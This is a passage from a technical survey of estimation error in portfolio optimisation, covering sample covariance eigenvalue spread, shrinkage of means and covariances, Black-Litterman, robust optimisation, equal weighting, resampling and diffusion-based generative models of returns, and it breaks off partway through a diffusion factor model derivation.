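Suppose the 500 stocks are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is then 1, and all portfolios whose squared weights add up to 1 are equally risky. The individual estimates are good, with sample variances typically within 4% of the true value and sample correlations within about 0.03 of zero, but the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.14 to 2.66.

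The mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published the law behind these numbers in 1967. It describes what happens when the number of assets N and the number of observations T both grow while their ratio stays fixed. If all the true eigenvalues are 1 and N is smaller than T, the sample eigenvalues fill the range

from (1 − √(N/T))² to (1 + √(N/T))².

Here N/T is 0.4. The sample eigenvalues still average 1, so the errors only spread them out. Doubling both the number of stocks and the number of days leaves the range as wide as before.

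The spread arises because a principal component can combine thousands of small errors. The last sample component is the combination of stocks that varied least in the sample. With 500 stocks, there are so many possible combinations that one will have varied very little by chance. Its sample variance is 0.14, but its true variance is 1. The optimizer's curse therefore affects the measurement of risk too. The portfolio formula divides by the eigenvalue, so for the same estimated return the investor takes a position in this component about 20 times as large as in the first, although the two are equally risky.

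Real stocks are correlated and their true eigenvalues differ, but the sample eigenvalues are still more dispersed than the true ones. Fonseca (2026), in *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio*, identifies this excess dispersion as what distorts portfolios formed by inverting the sample matrix. Long histories may not fix the problem for a broad market. Cetingoz and Lehalle (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Portfolios*, note that 30 years of daily returns give only about 7,500 observations for thousands of companies. With 3,000 companies, N/T is again 0.4.

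### What this does to the minimum-variance portfolio

The minimum-variance portfolio does not use expected returns, so any performance it loses to estimation error is due to the covariances. Treating the portfolio as a regression gives a simple expression for this loss.

Any fully invested portfolio of N stocks is equivalent to putting all the money in one stock and then making N − 1 swaps, each of which sells some of that stock to buy one of the others. The minimum-variance portfolio uses the swaps that best cancel the first stock's fluctuations. Finding them is the same as regressing the first stock's return on the N − 1 differences between its return and the others' returns. The residual variance of this regression is the variance of the portfolio.

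A regression always fits some noise. With N coefficients (N − 1 swaps and a constant), the unexplained variance in the sample averages about 1 − N/T times its true minimum. On new data the noise in the coefficients adds to the variance. For independent, normally distributed returns, the true variance of the estimated portfolio averages (T − 2)/(T − N − 1) times the minimum. In large samples, therefore,

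apparent variance ≈ (1 − N/T) × true minimum

realised variance ≈ true minimum / (1 − N/T).

The physicists Szilárd Pafka and Imre Kondor derived the large-sample factor for portfolios in 2003, though the regression theory behind it is much older. For 500 stocks and 1,250 days, the portfolio appears to have 0.6 times the lowest possible variance and actually has 1.67 times. In volatility, if the true minimum is 10% a year:

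| Days of data for 500 stocks | N/T | Apparent volatility | Realised volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.40 | 7.7% | 12.9% |
| 750 | 0.67 | 5.8% | 17.3% |
| 550 | 0.91 | 3.0% | 33.2% |

As the number of days of data falls towards the number of stocks, the apparent volatility of the estimated minimum-variance portfolio approaches zero, while its realised volatility grows without limit. If the stocks are uncorrelated and equally volatile, the true minimum-variance portfolio holds equal amounts of each, so an investor who ignored the data and held equal amounts would do better.

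Estimating the means of so many assets causes a far larger loss. Suppose an investor with γ = 3 knew the covariance matrix of the 500 stocks perfectly and estimated only their expected returns from the same five years. With N stocks and Y years of data, the expected annual loss is N/(2γY), or 500/30, which is about 1,670 percentage points of certainty equivalent. A loss this large requires enormous positions that no sensible investor would hold. Using daily prices would not reduce the expected loss.

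Many covariance errors are also harmless to the minimum-variance portfolio. Every asset has the same covariance with that portfolio, and if estimation errors shift all those covariances by an equal amount, the estimated weights are still correct. For example, overstating every variance and covariance by 20% leaves the weights unchanged. Fonseca shows that, to a first approximation, the excess variance depends on the errors only through N − 1 numbers, which measure how unevenly the errors affect each asset's covariance with the true portfolio. A matrix estimate with larger entry-by-entry errors can therefore produce a better portfolio than one with smaller errors.

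Extreme returns make estimation error shrink more slowly as data is added. Merton's formula for the error in a variance assumes normal returns, and any such formula needs the average fourth power of returns to be finite. Fonseca considers returns with tails so heavy that this average is infinite. If the chance of a move larger than x falls roughly as 1/x³ (a tail index of 3), the excess variance shrinks in proportion to T^(−2/3) instead of 1/T, so halving it takes about 2.8 times as much data instead of twice as much. His simulations supported the predicted rates, except when some combinations of assets were much less risky than others.

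### Why old data stop helping

All these calculations assume constant means and covariances, but Merton's estimates of the American market's volatility vary widely. Volatility was 27.9% a year from mid-1926 to mid-1946 and 13.8% from mid-1946 to mid-1978. The average for the 52 years was 20.4%, which describes neither period well. His four-year estimates, converted to annual volatility, range from about 46% in 1930–34 to 11% in 1962–66.

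As Broadie noted, investors therefore face a trade-off, because a longer return history reduces estimation error but may mix periods when markets behaved differently. Avdis and Wachter (2013), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the equity premium*, describe the same difficulty in estimating the average return of stocks over bills, since only older data can make the estimate more precise and those data may be less relevant to the present.

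A simple model shows where the trade-off falls. Suppose that an asset's true mean changes every year by a random amount with a standard deviation of s, and that the investor estimates today's mean by averaging the last Y years. The expected squared error is approximately

σ²/Y + s²Y/3.

The left-hand term is sampling noise, and the right-hand term is the error from using out-of-date returns. Their sum is smallest when Y = √3 σ/s. With 20% volatility and a mean that drifts by one point a year, the best window is 35 years, and the typical error is still 4.8 points, which is most of a typical expected excess return. Using 100 years raises the error to 6.1 points. This trade-off also explains why Cornuéjols, Elçi and Patil found that histories of intermediate length produced the best portfolios.

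Drift over time is less of a problem for a single volatility. One year of daily returns is enough to estimate it to within about 4.5% of its value, so the investor can discard old data and follow the changes. The investor can't do this with a large covariance matrix. The sample matrix for 500 stocks has no inverse unless the history is longer than 500 days, and the table above suggests that even three years of data gives a poor estimate. Adding assets therefore forces the investor to use older data.

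Statistical methods can make better use of data from a changing market, but they need an assumption about what has stayed the same. If the market's Sharpe ratio is constant while its volatility changes, dividing each period's excess return by that period's volatility makes all periods equally informative about the ratio, so volatile periods don't dominate the estimate. On the 52 years of data, Merton obtained an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.65 with this scaling and 0.39 without it. Leaving out 1930–34 changed the scaled estimate by 8% and an estimate that assumed constant volatility by 33%. The scaled estimate is more stable, but it is right only if the Sharpe ratio was constant. Merton also considered a constant expected excess return and one proportional to variance, but did not test which model forecast best. He doubted that return data could easily show which was correct, because changes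 in the expected return probably explain little of the movement in prices.

### What structure can supply

Assumptions help much more with covariances than with expected returns. If stocks move together only because they all respond to the market, the covariance matrix for 500 stocks depends on one market variance, 500 sensitivities to the market and 500 variances for the stocks' own news. That is 1,001 numbers instead of 125,250, and daily data are enough to estimate most of them well. The assumption is not quite true, so it introduces some bias, but it removes most of the noise. Shrinkage, which pulls the sample matrix towards a simpler one, also accepts some bias to reduce noise.

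Yadav, Sharma and Mehra (2026), in *Shrinkage Estimators for Mean and Covariance*, found this difference between the two inputs in stock data from six markets between 2012 and 2024. They combined several estimators of the means with up to eleven of the covariance matrix, re-estimated the portfolios from one year of daily returns at a time, and ranked them on later returns. One shrinkage estimator of the covariance matrix was repeatedly among the best portfolios. The plain sample mean did best among the estimators of the means, and minimum-variance portfolios, which use no means, suited the widest range of investors. The covariance result is more reliable, because eleven or twelve years of returns leave a standard error of about 6 percentage points on the mean annual return of an asset with 20% volatility, so the ranking of mean estimators could easily be luck.

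Structure can also reduce the number of unknown means. An investor might assume that all 500 stocks have the same expected excess return, or that each one's is proportional to its sensitivity to the market. Either assumption stops spurious differences between stocks from affecting the portfolio. But the market's own expected excess return is still unknown, and the standard error of its estimate is still σ/√Y. To improve the estimate, Merton required it to be positive, as economic theory implies, and suggested adding surveys of investors' expectations and company accounts. All of these bring in information from outside the return history. Error in the means comes mostly from having too few years of data, unlike error in the covariance matrix, which a good assumption about how assets move together can reduce.

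## What reduces the error and what only moves it

Every remedy for estimation error adds something to the return history, such as a target for the estimates or a limit on the holdings. The addition lowers the sampling noise, but it can be wrong. A remedy reduces the error if it lowers the expected out-of-sample loss across the true means and covariances that an investor should consider plausible. If the bias it introduces raises that loss by as much as the reduction in noise lowers it, the remedy only moves the error. This is easy to overlook because a biased portfolio can look sensible and barely change from one sample to the next.

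### One remedy with two targets

Suppose an investor with γ = 3 can hold ten uncorrelated stocks, each with 20% volatility. Five have a true expected excess return of 4% a year and five of 8%. The investor knows the covariance matrix and estimates the means from 30 years of returns, so the plug-in portfolio's expected loss, N/(2γT), is 5.56 percentage points a year.

Shrinkage replaces the sample means μ̂ with (1 − φ)μ̂ + φm, where m is a target and φ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. Only a fraction 1 − φ of the sampling error survives, but the estimate picks up φ times the target's own error, m − μ. Putting both into the loss formula gives

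expected loss = [(1 − φ)² N/T + φ² d²] / (2γ),

where d² = (m − μ)′Σ⁻¹(m − μ) measures how far the target is from the truth. The table compares a target of 6% for every stock, which is the true average, with a target of 12%. Losses are in percentage points a year.

| Estimate of the means | Loss from noise | Loss from bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample means | 5.56 | 0 | 5.56 |
| Halfway to 6% | 1.39 | 0.42 | 1.81 |
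| Halfway to 12% | 1.39 | 4.17 | 5.56 |
| All the way to 6% | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| All the way to 12% | 0 | 16.67 | 16.67 |

Shrinking the estimated means halfway toward 6% removes two-thirds of the loss. Shrinking them halfway toward 12% removes just as much noise but adds an equal amount of bias, so the total loss is unchanged. If the stocks' true means had been 10% and 14%, the results for the two targets would have been reversed. We therefore cannot tell from one market whether a remedy works, and the definition has to refer to a range of plausible markets.

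Shrinking only a quarter of the way to 12% lowers the loss to 4.17 points. Any fixed target helps if the shrinkage fraction φ is small enough, but the best φ depends on d², which the investor doesn't know.

### Shrinking the means

In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein showed how to set φ from the data. Sampling error tends to push the sample means away from the target, so their squared distance from it, D² = (μ̂ − m)′Σ⁻¹(μ̂ − m), averages d² + N/T. The best φ is (N/T)/(d² + N/T). James and Stein replaced the unknown denominator with D² and reduced N to N − 2 in the numerator:

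φ = (N − 2)/(T D²).

With three or more assets, this shrinkage lowers the expected loss whatever the true means are. In the example, the loss falls from 5.56 points to 2.17 with the 6% target and to 4.58 with the 12% target. A bad target does no harm on average, because φ is small when the sample means are far from the target.

This is the closest the field comes to a guaranteed reduction in error, but the guarantee assumes a known covariance matrix, constant true means and no limits on the holdings. So it does not cover the long-only portfolios of Yadav and colleagues, in which the plain sample mean did better than the shrunken estimates.

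Philippe Jorion adapted the idea to portfolios in the 1980s. He pulled every mean towards the estimated mean of the minimum-variance portfolio by a fraction φ = (N + 2)/(N + 2 + T D²). This assumes that the true means cluster around a common value, and the pull may also be too weak. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) reports values of φ from 0.31 to 0.66 in its stock data, and the resulting weights were still much closer to the plug-in weights than to the best ones. *Why estimation alone causes Markowitz portfolio selection to fail* (Mynbayeva, Lamb and Zhao, 2022) points out that pulling all the means towards one value by the same fraction leaves their ranking unchanged. For an investor who simply buys the asset with the highest estimate, shrinkage therefore corrects an over-optimistic estimate of the return without changing which asset is bought.

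A Bayesian investor reaches similar estimates by starting with a prior, a probability distribution for the true means chosen before seeing the data. The prior helps little unless it contains information. With a diffuse prior, which favours no particular values, the investor keeps the sample means and multiplies the covariance matrix by 1 + 1/T for T months of data, an increase of less than 1% after 120 months. Ľuboš Pástor and Robert Stambaugh instead centred the prior on an asset-pricing model, a theory of which risks earn higher returns, so the investor has to decide how far to trust that theory.

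### Shrinking or structuring the covariances

Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf's linear shrinkage replaces the sample covariance matrix with

(1 − δ)Σ̂ + δvI,

where v is the average sample variance, I is the identity matrix and δ is the strength of the pull. The principal components stay the same and every eigenvalue moves a fraction δ of the way to the average. For the 500 uncorrelated stocks with 1,250 days of data, the sample eigenvalues ran from 0.14 to 2.66. With δ = 0.5 they run from 0.57 to 1.83, so the ratio of largest to smallest falls from 19 to about 3.

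Ledoit and Wolf choose δ to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix entries, which Fonseca's result implies is not the same as minimising the portfolio's loss. Linear shrinkage also treats every eigenvalue alike, although in real markets the first true eigenvalue is far above the average. Ledoit and Wolf's later nonlinear method adjusts each eigenvalue separately, which requires weaker assumptions about the true eigenvalues, but it keeps the sample components and so cannot correct errors in their directions. Of the estimators Yadav and colleagues tested, the best was a linear one by Ledoit and Wolf whose target gives all assets the same variance and all pairs the same covariance.

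Shrinking a covariance matrix can help even when the matrix is correct. Suppose an investor knows the covariance matrix of stocks A and B exactly but shrinks it by a tenth towards a matrix with no correlation. The eigenvalue for the difference between the stocks rises from 0.002 to 0.0058, so any bet on that difference falls to about a third of its former size. With means estimated from 30 years of data, the expected loss falls from 1.11 points a year to 0.68, because the shrinkage offsets the optimiser's overreaction to errors in the means. Shrinkage increases the expected loss if the two stocks' true expected returns differ by more than about 1.5 points, because the investor then bets too little on a real difference.

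Factor models extend the earlier one-market structure to several common influences, such as the market and interest rates. With five factors, the covariance matrix for 500 stocks depends on 3,015 numbers, far fewer than the 125,250 in an unrestricted matrix. Diffusion factor models, a recent type of generative model, also rely on a factor structure.

A factor model gets correlations wrong wherever stocks share a source of risk that the factors miss. If the factors explained only a correlation of 0.3 between A and B, the model would put the volatility of a portfolio split equally between them at 16.1%, while the true figure is 19.7%. More data would not correct this. The model is usually still worth using for a large universe of stocks, but an investor who holds many close competitors should check the correlations that the factors leave unexplained.

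### Beliefs, worst cases and limits

Fischer Black and Robert Litterman, who published their method in 1992, avoided sample means altogether. They assumed that the market portfolio, with weights w_m, is already optimal and worked backwards through the formula to the expected returns that would make it so, π = γΣw_m. The investor then adds views. If the rows of a matrix P are the portfolios the views concern, q lists the returns the investor expects from them and Ω describes the uncertainty of the views, the adjusted means are

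π + ΣP′(Ω/τ + PΣP′)⁻¹(q − Pπ).

In the Black-Litterman model, an investor without views holds the market portfolio. The error in the means remains, but it moves into the assumption that the market is efficient, the investor's views, and τ, which sets how much those views count.

Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2012), in *Deconstructing Black-Litterman*, give an example with eight asset classes. The implied return on American shares is 1.5 percentage points a year lower than on a mix of French, German and British shares. The investor expects American shares to earn 5 points more than the mix, with an uncertainty of 5 points. The combined estimate is 4.5 points more, and the French holding goes from 6% of the portfolio to a short position of 6.5%. Lowering τ until no short positions remain brings the French holding to zero.

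That example uses τ = 1. Another interpretation sets τ to one divided by the number of years of return history, which is 1/18 here. The combined estimate would then be only about 1 point. Michaud and colleagues object that investors tune τ until they like the portfolio. They sell a competing method, but the example supports their objection, because τ has no agreed value and can largely determine the result.

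In robust optimisation, the investor specifies a set of plausible expected return vectors around the estimate and chooses the portfolio that does best if the least favourable one is true. Cornuéjols and colleagues use an ellipsoid, which amounts to subtracting κ√(w′Ξw) from the portfolio's estimated return, where the matrix Ξ determines the ellipsoid's shape and κ its size.

If Ξ is the covariance matrix, the penalty is κ times the portfolio's volatility. An investor who can hold bills and sell short then chooses

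w = (1 − κ/θ̂) (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ̂,

where θ̂ is the highest Sharpe ratio according to the estimates, and holds only bills if κ exceeds θ̂. This is the plug-in portfolio scaled down, or equivalently the result of shrinking every mean towards zero. Bernd Scherer had shown in 2007 that this common choice of Ξ is a form of shrinkage. It can still help a great deal. For the earlier investor with 25 assets and 120 months of data, halving every position raises the average certainty equivalent from −25% a year to about 2%. The best possible scaling reaches 4.8%, compared with 17% for the true optimum, because the proportions are still wrong.

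Cornuéjols and colleagues prove that when the set can take other shapes, then for any estimate of the means, however bad, some Ξ and κ bring the robust portfolio arbitrarily close to the true optimum. But they construct Ξ from the optimal portfolio, so an investor would already have to know that portfolio to build it. They therefore use the theorem only to motivate an experimental search for good settings.

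A ban on short sales is a cruder safeguard with a similar effect. Suppose the investor again estimates A's expected return at 7% when the true figure for both stocks is 6%. With the ban, the investor puts 58% in A and nothing in B, and the loss falls from 0.43 points a year to 0.08. An unrestricted investor would choose the same portfolio after raising the estimate for B from 6% to 6.65%, so the ban has the same effect as moving B's estimate towards A's. If A's expected return really is 7%, the investor loses 0.18 points because of the ban.

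Ravi Jagannathan and Tongshu Ma showed in 2003 that the same holds for the minimum-variance portfolio. The assets that the optimiser would sell short tend to have high estimated covariances with the others, and banning short sales has the same effect as lowering those estimates. They found that with the ban in place, the sample covariance matrix did almost as well as factor models or shrinkage. Adding a second remedy to a strong one may therefore help little.

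### Equal weighting

Putting 1/N of the money in each of N assets uses no estimates, so it has no sampling noise and all its error is bias. DeMiguel and colleagues used it as a benchmark for fourteen optimising models, including plug-in, Bayesian, minimum-variance, short-sale-constrained and mixed portfolios, on seven sets of monthly returns. They estimated each model on the previous 120 months, recorded the next month's return, moved forward a month and repeated. None of the fourteen was consistently better than equal weighting in Sharpe ratio, certainty equivalent or turnover. The published version, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), reaches the same conclusion.

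Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023. The original data ended in 2004. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios from both studies for three of the datasets. The "size and value" dataset contains 20 portfolios of American shares grouped by company size and book-to-market ratio, plus the market and three long-short portfolios.

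| Dataset | Study | Equal weights | Plug-in, in sample | Plug-in, out of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American sectors | DeMiguel and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| American sectors | Gelmini and Uberti | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| National indices | DeMiguel and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| National indices | Gelmini and Uberti | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Size and value | DeMiguel and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.54 | −0.00 |
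| Size and value | Gelmini and Uberti | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

In the newer data, more strategies beat equal weighting, but again none did so on every dataset and measure. Gelmini and Uberti attribute the increase to higher market volatility. A simpler possibility is that the best portfolio in the size and value data was much better than the equal-weighted one, so a strategy could lose more to estimation error and still beat equal weighting.

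In the original study, the plug-in weight on a world stock index ranged from −80,009% to +256,461%. The weights were this extreme partly because DeMiguel and colleagues rescaled every portfolio to be fully invested, which means dividing by a sum of weights that can be close to zero. They report similar conclusions for portfolios that may include bills.

The study is best known for its estimate that the plug-in portfolio needs about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. The utility formulas show where these numbers come from. If the investor knows the covariance matrix, the plug-in portfolio's expected utility is (θ² − N/T)/(2γ). An equal-weighted portfolio of the right overall size has a utility of θ₁²/(2γ), where θ₁ is its Sharpe ratio. The plug-in portfolio therefore wins once

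T > N / (θ² − θ₁²).

DeMiguel and colleagues assumed monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 for the best portfolio and 0.12 for equal weighting, based on the American stock market. For 25 assets, the formula then gives 3,086 months, or 257 years. With ratios of 0.40 and 0.20, it gives 208 months. The 257-year figure therefore depends mostly on the assumption that equal weighting is already nearly optimal. The comparison also favours equal weighting by assuming that the investor knows how much to put into the equally weighted portfolio.

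Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain when that assumption holds. They prove that if a single factor determines all expected returns and the remaining risks diversify away, the Sharpe ratio of equal weighting approaches the highest possible one as the number of assets grows. DeMiguel and colleagues simulated a one-factor market in which the best monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.148, and equal weighting achieved 0.136 with ten assets and 0.147 with fifty. When they raised average asset-specific volatility from 20% to 75% a year, the Sharpe ratio of equal weighting with ten assets fell to 0.084, and 360 months of data were enough for the plug-in portfolio to outperform it. Whether equal weighting is a good target therefore depends on the market, as it does for the 6% and 12% targets.

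### The reply, and rules that mix the two

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed the poor results on expected returns estimated from short rolling samples, which often gave implausible estimates. With longer samples, or even with simple but plausible assumptions about returns, their optimised portfolios beat equal weighting out of sample. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025), in a brief restatement under the same title, say that the earlier studies extrapolated five years of returns.

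That description does not fit DeMiguel and colleagues well. Their main results use ten years of data, and letting the sample grow over time improved the optimised portfolios only slightly. But the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Replacing sample means with plausible assumptions is the same as shrinking them fully to a target, and the optimiser can then make use of the covariances. DeMiguel and colleagues also found that ignoring the sample means and limiting short sales was among the better approaches, and they offered equal weighting only as a benchmark.

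Kan and Zhou mixed the plug-in portfolio with the minimum-variance portfolio and bills, and later rules mix the plug-in portfolio with equal weights. If the covariance matrix is known, putting a fraction φ into equal weights is the same as shrinking the estimated means towards the means that would make equal weights optimal. The earlier loss formula therefore applies, with d² = θ² − θ₁² if the equal-weighted part is the right size.

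For 25 assets, 120 months and monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, the best φ is 96%. Even an investor who knew this figure would gain only about 2% in certainty equivalent over pure equal weighting, and the loss from having to estimate it could easily be larger. This fits Yuan and Zhou's finding that such mixtures beat equal weighting when there are few assets relative to the number of periods, but not when there are many. For large numbers of assets, they add portfolios based on known return patterns or machine-learning forecasts, which improved performance substantially in their data, but they warn that the patterns may not last.

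*Bayesian Parametric Portfolio Policies* (2026) also limits positions according to how uncertain the estimates are, using rules that set weights directly from predictive signals. Allowing for uncertainty in a rule's coefficients adds an estimation-risk term to the portfolio's variance. This term reduces holdings most when the signals are strongest. With 242 signals and six factors between 1973 and 2023, the Bayesian rule had a higher Sharpe ratio and much lower turnover than the same rule without the correction.

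### Resampling

Researchers had long used artificial return histories to diagnose estimation error. Richard Michaud's resampling, from 1998, was the first prominent method to use synthetic returns as a remedy. Michaud and Michaud describe the procedure:

1. Fit a normal distribution to the data and draw an artificial history from it, for example 120 months of returns.
2. Estimate the means and covariances from that history and compute the optimal portfolios.
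3. Repeat this many times.
4. Average the weights of the portfolios that correspond to the same attitude to risk.

If the investor pooled all the artificial returns into one very large sample, its means and covariances would converge to the investor's original estimates, and the optimiser would return the same plug-in portfolio as before.

Averaging the weights achieves nothing either if the investor faces no constraints. For a given covariance matrix, the weights (1/γ)Σ̂⁻¹μ̂ are proportional to the means, so overestimates and underestimates cancel and the average is again the plug-in portfolio. Re-estimating the covariances in each artificial history makes the result worse because it inflates the average position by a factor of T/(T − N − 2). Michaud and Michaud acknowledge that resampling does not improve unconstrained portfolios.

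Constraints stop the errors from cancelling. Suppose an investor with γ = 3 must be fully invested in A and B, cannot sell short, and estimates from 30 years of data that their expected excess returns are 7% and 6%. The optimiser puts everything into A. In artificial histories, the estimated gap is sometimes larger than one point, but the investor cannot put more than 100% of the portfolio into A. When the gap is smaller or negative, the optimiser buys some B. The average portfolio across these histories is about 80% A and 20% B.

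If the two stocks truly have the same expected return, resampling lowers the loss from 0.15 points a year to 0.05. If the estimates were right, it loses 0.11 points. The artificial histories cannot show which is the case, because the investor generated all of them from the same two estimates. Resampling helps when the truly best portfolio is more diversified than the one the optimiser chooses, which is an assumption about the market. Michaud and Michaud themselves describe the constraints as a kind of prior.

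The user also chooses the length of each artificial history. Very long histories reproduce the plug-in portfolio, and very short ones lead to a portfolio that ignores the estimates. Michaud and Michaud present the length as a measure of the investor's confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their firm sells resampling, which is patented.

In *Resampled Frontiers vs Diffuse Bayes*, Markowitz and Usmen (2003) compared Michaud's resampling method with optimisation using Bayesian estimates based on a diffuse prior. They created ten sets of true parameters for eight asset classes and simulated 100 return histories from each set. They applied both methods to each history and scored the resulting portfolios with the true parameters. Michaud's method did better on average, which surprised them. It also did better in each of the 30 separate comparisons, according to Michaud and Michaud (2008) in *Defense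 of Markowitz-Usmen*.

Harvey, Liechty and Liechty argued in *Bayes vs. Resampling* (2008) that a rough numerical approximation had handicapped the Bayesian player. With a more standard algorithm, the two players roughly tied. They then proposed a new game based on the next period's return, and the Bayesian player always won it. In *Parameter Uncertainty in Asset Allocation*, they wrote that the two methods differ in principle, in that resampling "maximizes and then averages instead of maximizing an average".

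Michaud and Michaud replied that the rematch had used an inferior version of resampling with too few simulations, which might explain the tie. Their stronger objection is that the new game scored portfolios with a predictive distribution based on the observed history instead of the true parameters. A Bayesian investor maximises expected utility under that same distribution and is therefore very unlikely to lose.

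The original contest is weaker evidence about Bayesian methods than it appears, because a diffuse prior leaves the sample means unchanged and barely changes the covariances. The Bayesian player was therefore much like a plug-in investor who could not sell short. Michaud and Michaud report that resampling also beat James-Stein estimates in their own simulations, but a fair test would also need a competitor with an informative prior and some true return distributions that do not reward diversification.

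## How a generative model of returns works and how it feeds an optimiser

A generative model is a probability distribution fitted to data and used to draw artificial observations. In portfolio work, one observation is usually a return vector, the list of all N assets' returns over the same day or month. The normal distribution in Michaud's resampling is a simple example. Newer methods use neural networks, functions whose many adjustable parameters let them fit distributions of almost any shape.

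A mean-variance optimiser uses only the average and covariance matrix of the artificial returns, which approach the mean and covariance matrix of the fitted distribution as the number of draws grows. A generative model is therefore another way to estimate μ and Σ, and it helps only if its estimates lead to better portfolios than those from other methods.

### From the bootstrap to neural networks

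The bootstrap is the simplest generative model. It picks past periods at random, with replacement, and reuses the whole return vector of each. The draws include the extreme returns of the real record but no new return vectors. A fitted normal distribution produces new return vectors but makes extreme ones too rare. Both models have the means and covariances of the sample, so the optimiser produces the plug-in portfolio from either. A normal distribution with a factor-model covariance matrix is just as easy to draw from, but it leads to a different portfolio because that matrix differs from the sample covariance matrix.

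Neural generators also fit the shape of the distribution. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network turns a list of random numbers into a return vector. A discriminator network receives a real or generated vector and outputs the probability D that it is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise a score and adjusting the generator to lower it. The score is the average of log D over real vectors plus the average of log(1 − D) over generated ones. After training, the user draws a return vector by feeding fresh random numbers into the generator. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Diffusion Factor Models* that GANs are unstable to train and prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of output found in the data. An optimiser that relied on such a generator could badly underestimate risk.

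A variational autoencoder, or VAE, compresses each return vector into a few hidden numbers and reconstructs the vector from them. An encoder network outputs a normal distribution for the hidden numbers, and a decoder network outputs a distribution for the returns given those numbers. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for the difference between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal. To draw a return vector, the user draws hidden numbers from a standard normal, runs the decoder on them and draws from the distribution it outputs. If the decoder is linear and its noise is normal and independent across assets, a VAE is an ordinary factor model with the hidden numbers as factors.

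A diffusion model uses a single network that estimates noise. Each training step adds random noise of a chosen strength to a real return vector and gives the network the noisy vector and the strength. The loss is the average squared error of the network's estimate of the added noise. To draw a new return vector, the user starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, usually adding some fresh noise at each step. *Diffusion Models in Finance* (Wang and Ventre, 2026) also covers a closely related method called flow matching, which trains a network to predict the difference x − z from a mixture of a noise vector z and a real vector x. To draw a new vector, the user follows the predicted direction from noise to data.

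Researchers in finance used GANs before diffusion models. In 2019, Jinsung Yoon, Daniel Jarrett and Mihaela van der Schaar introduced TimeGAN, which combined a GAN with an autoencoder and an extra loss for predicting the next step of a series. In 2020, Magnus Wiese and colleagues published Quant GANs, which generated long series of daily returns for a stock index, with realistic extreme returns and clusters of volatile days. Both were designed mainly to reproduce how a series behaves over time, which matters for pricing options or testing trading rules but helps little in estimating the covariance matrix of 500 stocks. Portfolio researchers have since increasingly used diffusion models.

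At two extremes, a diffusion model gives the same results as an older method. If the network can compute only linear functions of the noisy returns, the loss is lowest when the generated returns follow the fitted normal distribution. If the network is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss on the training data, it regenerates the training returns, as the bootstrap does. In both cases the optimiser produces the plug-in portfolio. The model can improve on this portfolio only if something keeps it away from both extremes, such as an assumed factor structure or a decision to stop training before the network memorises the data.

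### Three uses of synthetic returns

Some researchers use a generator to replace a short history of returns with a much longer artificial one. Chen and colleagues train a diffusion model on five years of daily returns, generate many new return vectors, and give the mean and covariance matrix Σ of those vectors to the optimiser. They mainly aim to reduce the noise in Σ, and they attribute most of their improvement in portfolio performance to their estimate of it.

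A conditional generator instead produces returns for the next period, given what investors know today about each company. It is mainly meant to reduce errors in the means. It uses characteristics that predict which stocks will do better, rather than long-run averages, and can be trained on all the stocks at once. It can also let Σ change from day to day. Any improvement depends on the characteristics having real and lasting predictive power.

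Other researchers generate whole paths of returns to train or stress-test a strategy. Wang and Ventre describe a system by Choudhary and colleagues that generates returns for the thirty Dow Jones shares with an adjustable crash severity. Choudhary and colleagues add these returns to the data from which a trading program learns by trial and error. Another system, CoFinDiff, generates Japanese share prices with a trend and volatility that the user chooses. Such paths address the small number of crises in any real history and the danger of fitting a strategy too closely to the one history that occurred. They are not meant to correct μ or Σ. The user has to decide how severe and how frequent the artificial crashes are, and a wrong choice will make the strategy too cautious or too bold.

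### The diffusion factor model, step by step

Chen and colleagues assume that the return vector is R = βF + ε. F contains k common factors, such as the market, which are not observed directly. The matrix β gives each asset's sensitivities to these factors, and ε contains the asset-specific parts of returns, which are normally distributed and independent across assets. The number of factors k is much smaller than the number of assets N. (Their paper uses d for N and n for the number of periods, T.) Their procedure has five steps.

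1. Add noise. At noise time s, the noisy vector is R_s = α_s R + √h_s Z, where α_s = e^(−s/2), h_s = 1 − α_s² and Z is a vector of independent standard normal draws. At s = 1, 61% of the original return remains and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.80. By s = 10, less than 1% of the return remains.
2. Train a network to estimate the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy vector's probability density. It points in the direction in which the density rises fastest.
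3. Start from a vector of pure noise and work backwards in small steps. A step of length Δ adds (R_s/2 + score) × Δ and fresh normal noise with variance Δ.
4. Stop at a small positive noise time s₀, because the score can grow without limit as the noise disappears. The result is one synthetic return vector. Repeat m times.
5. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the m vectors and pass them to the optimiser.

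Training does not require the true score, which is unknown. Suppose a return, measured in standard deviations, is 2, and the noise draw Z at s = 1 is −0.5. The noisy return is then about 0.82. The training target is the negated and rescaled noise, −Z/√h_s, which is 0.63 here. Many other combinations of return and noise also produce 0.82, so no network can predict the target exactly every time. The output with the lowest expected squared error is the average target over all these combinations, which equals the score.

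With hundreds of stocks, the score is a function of hundreds of variables, far too many for a network to learn from a few years of data without further assumptions. The factor structure removes most of the difficulty because it implies that

score = α_s Λ_s⁻¹ β F̂ − Λ_s⁻¹ R_s.

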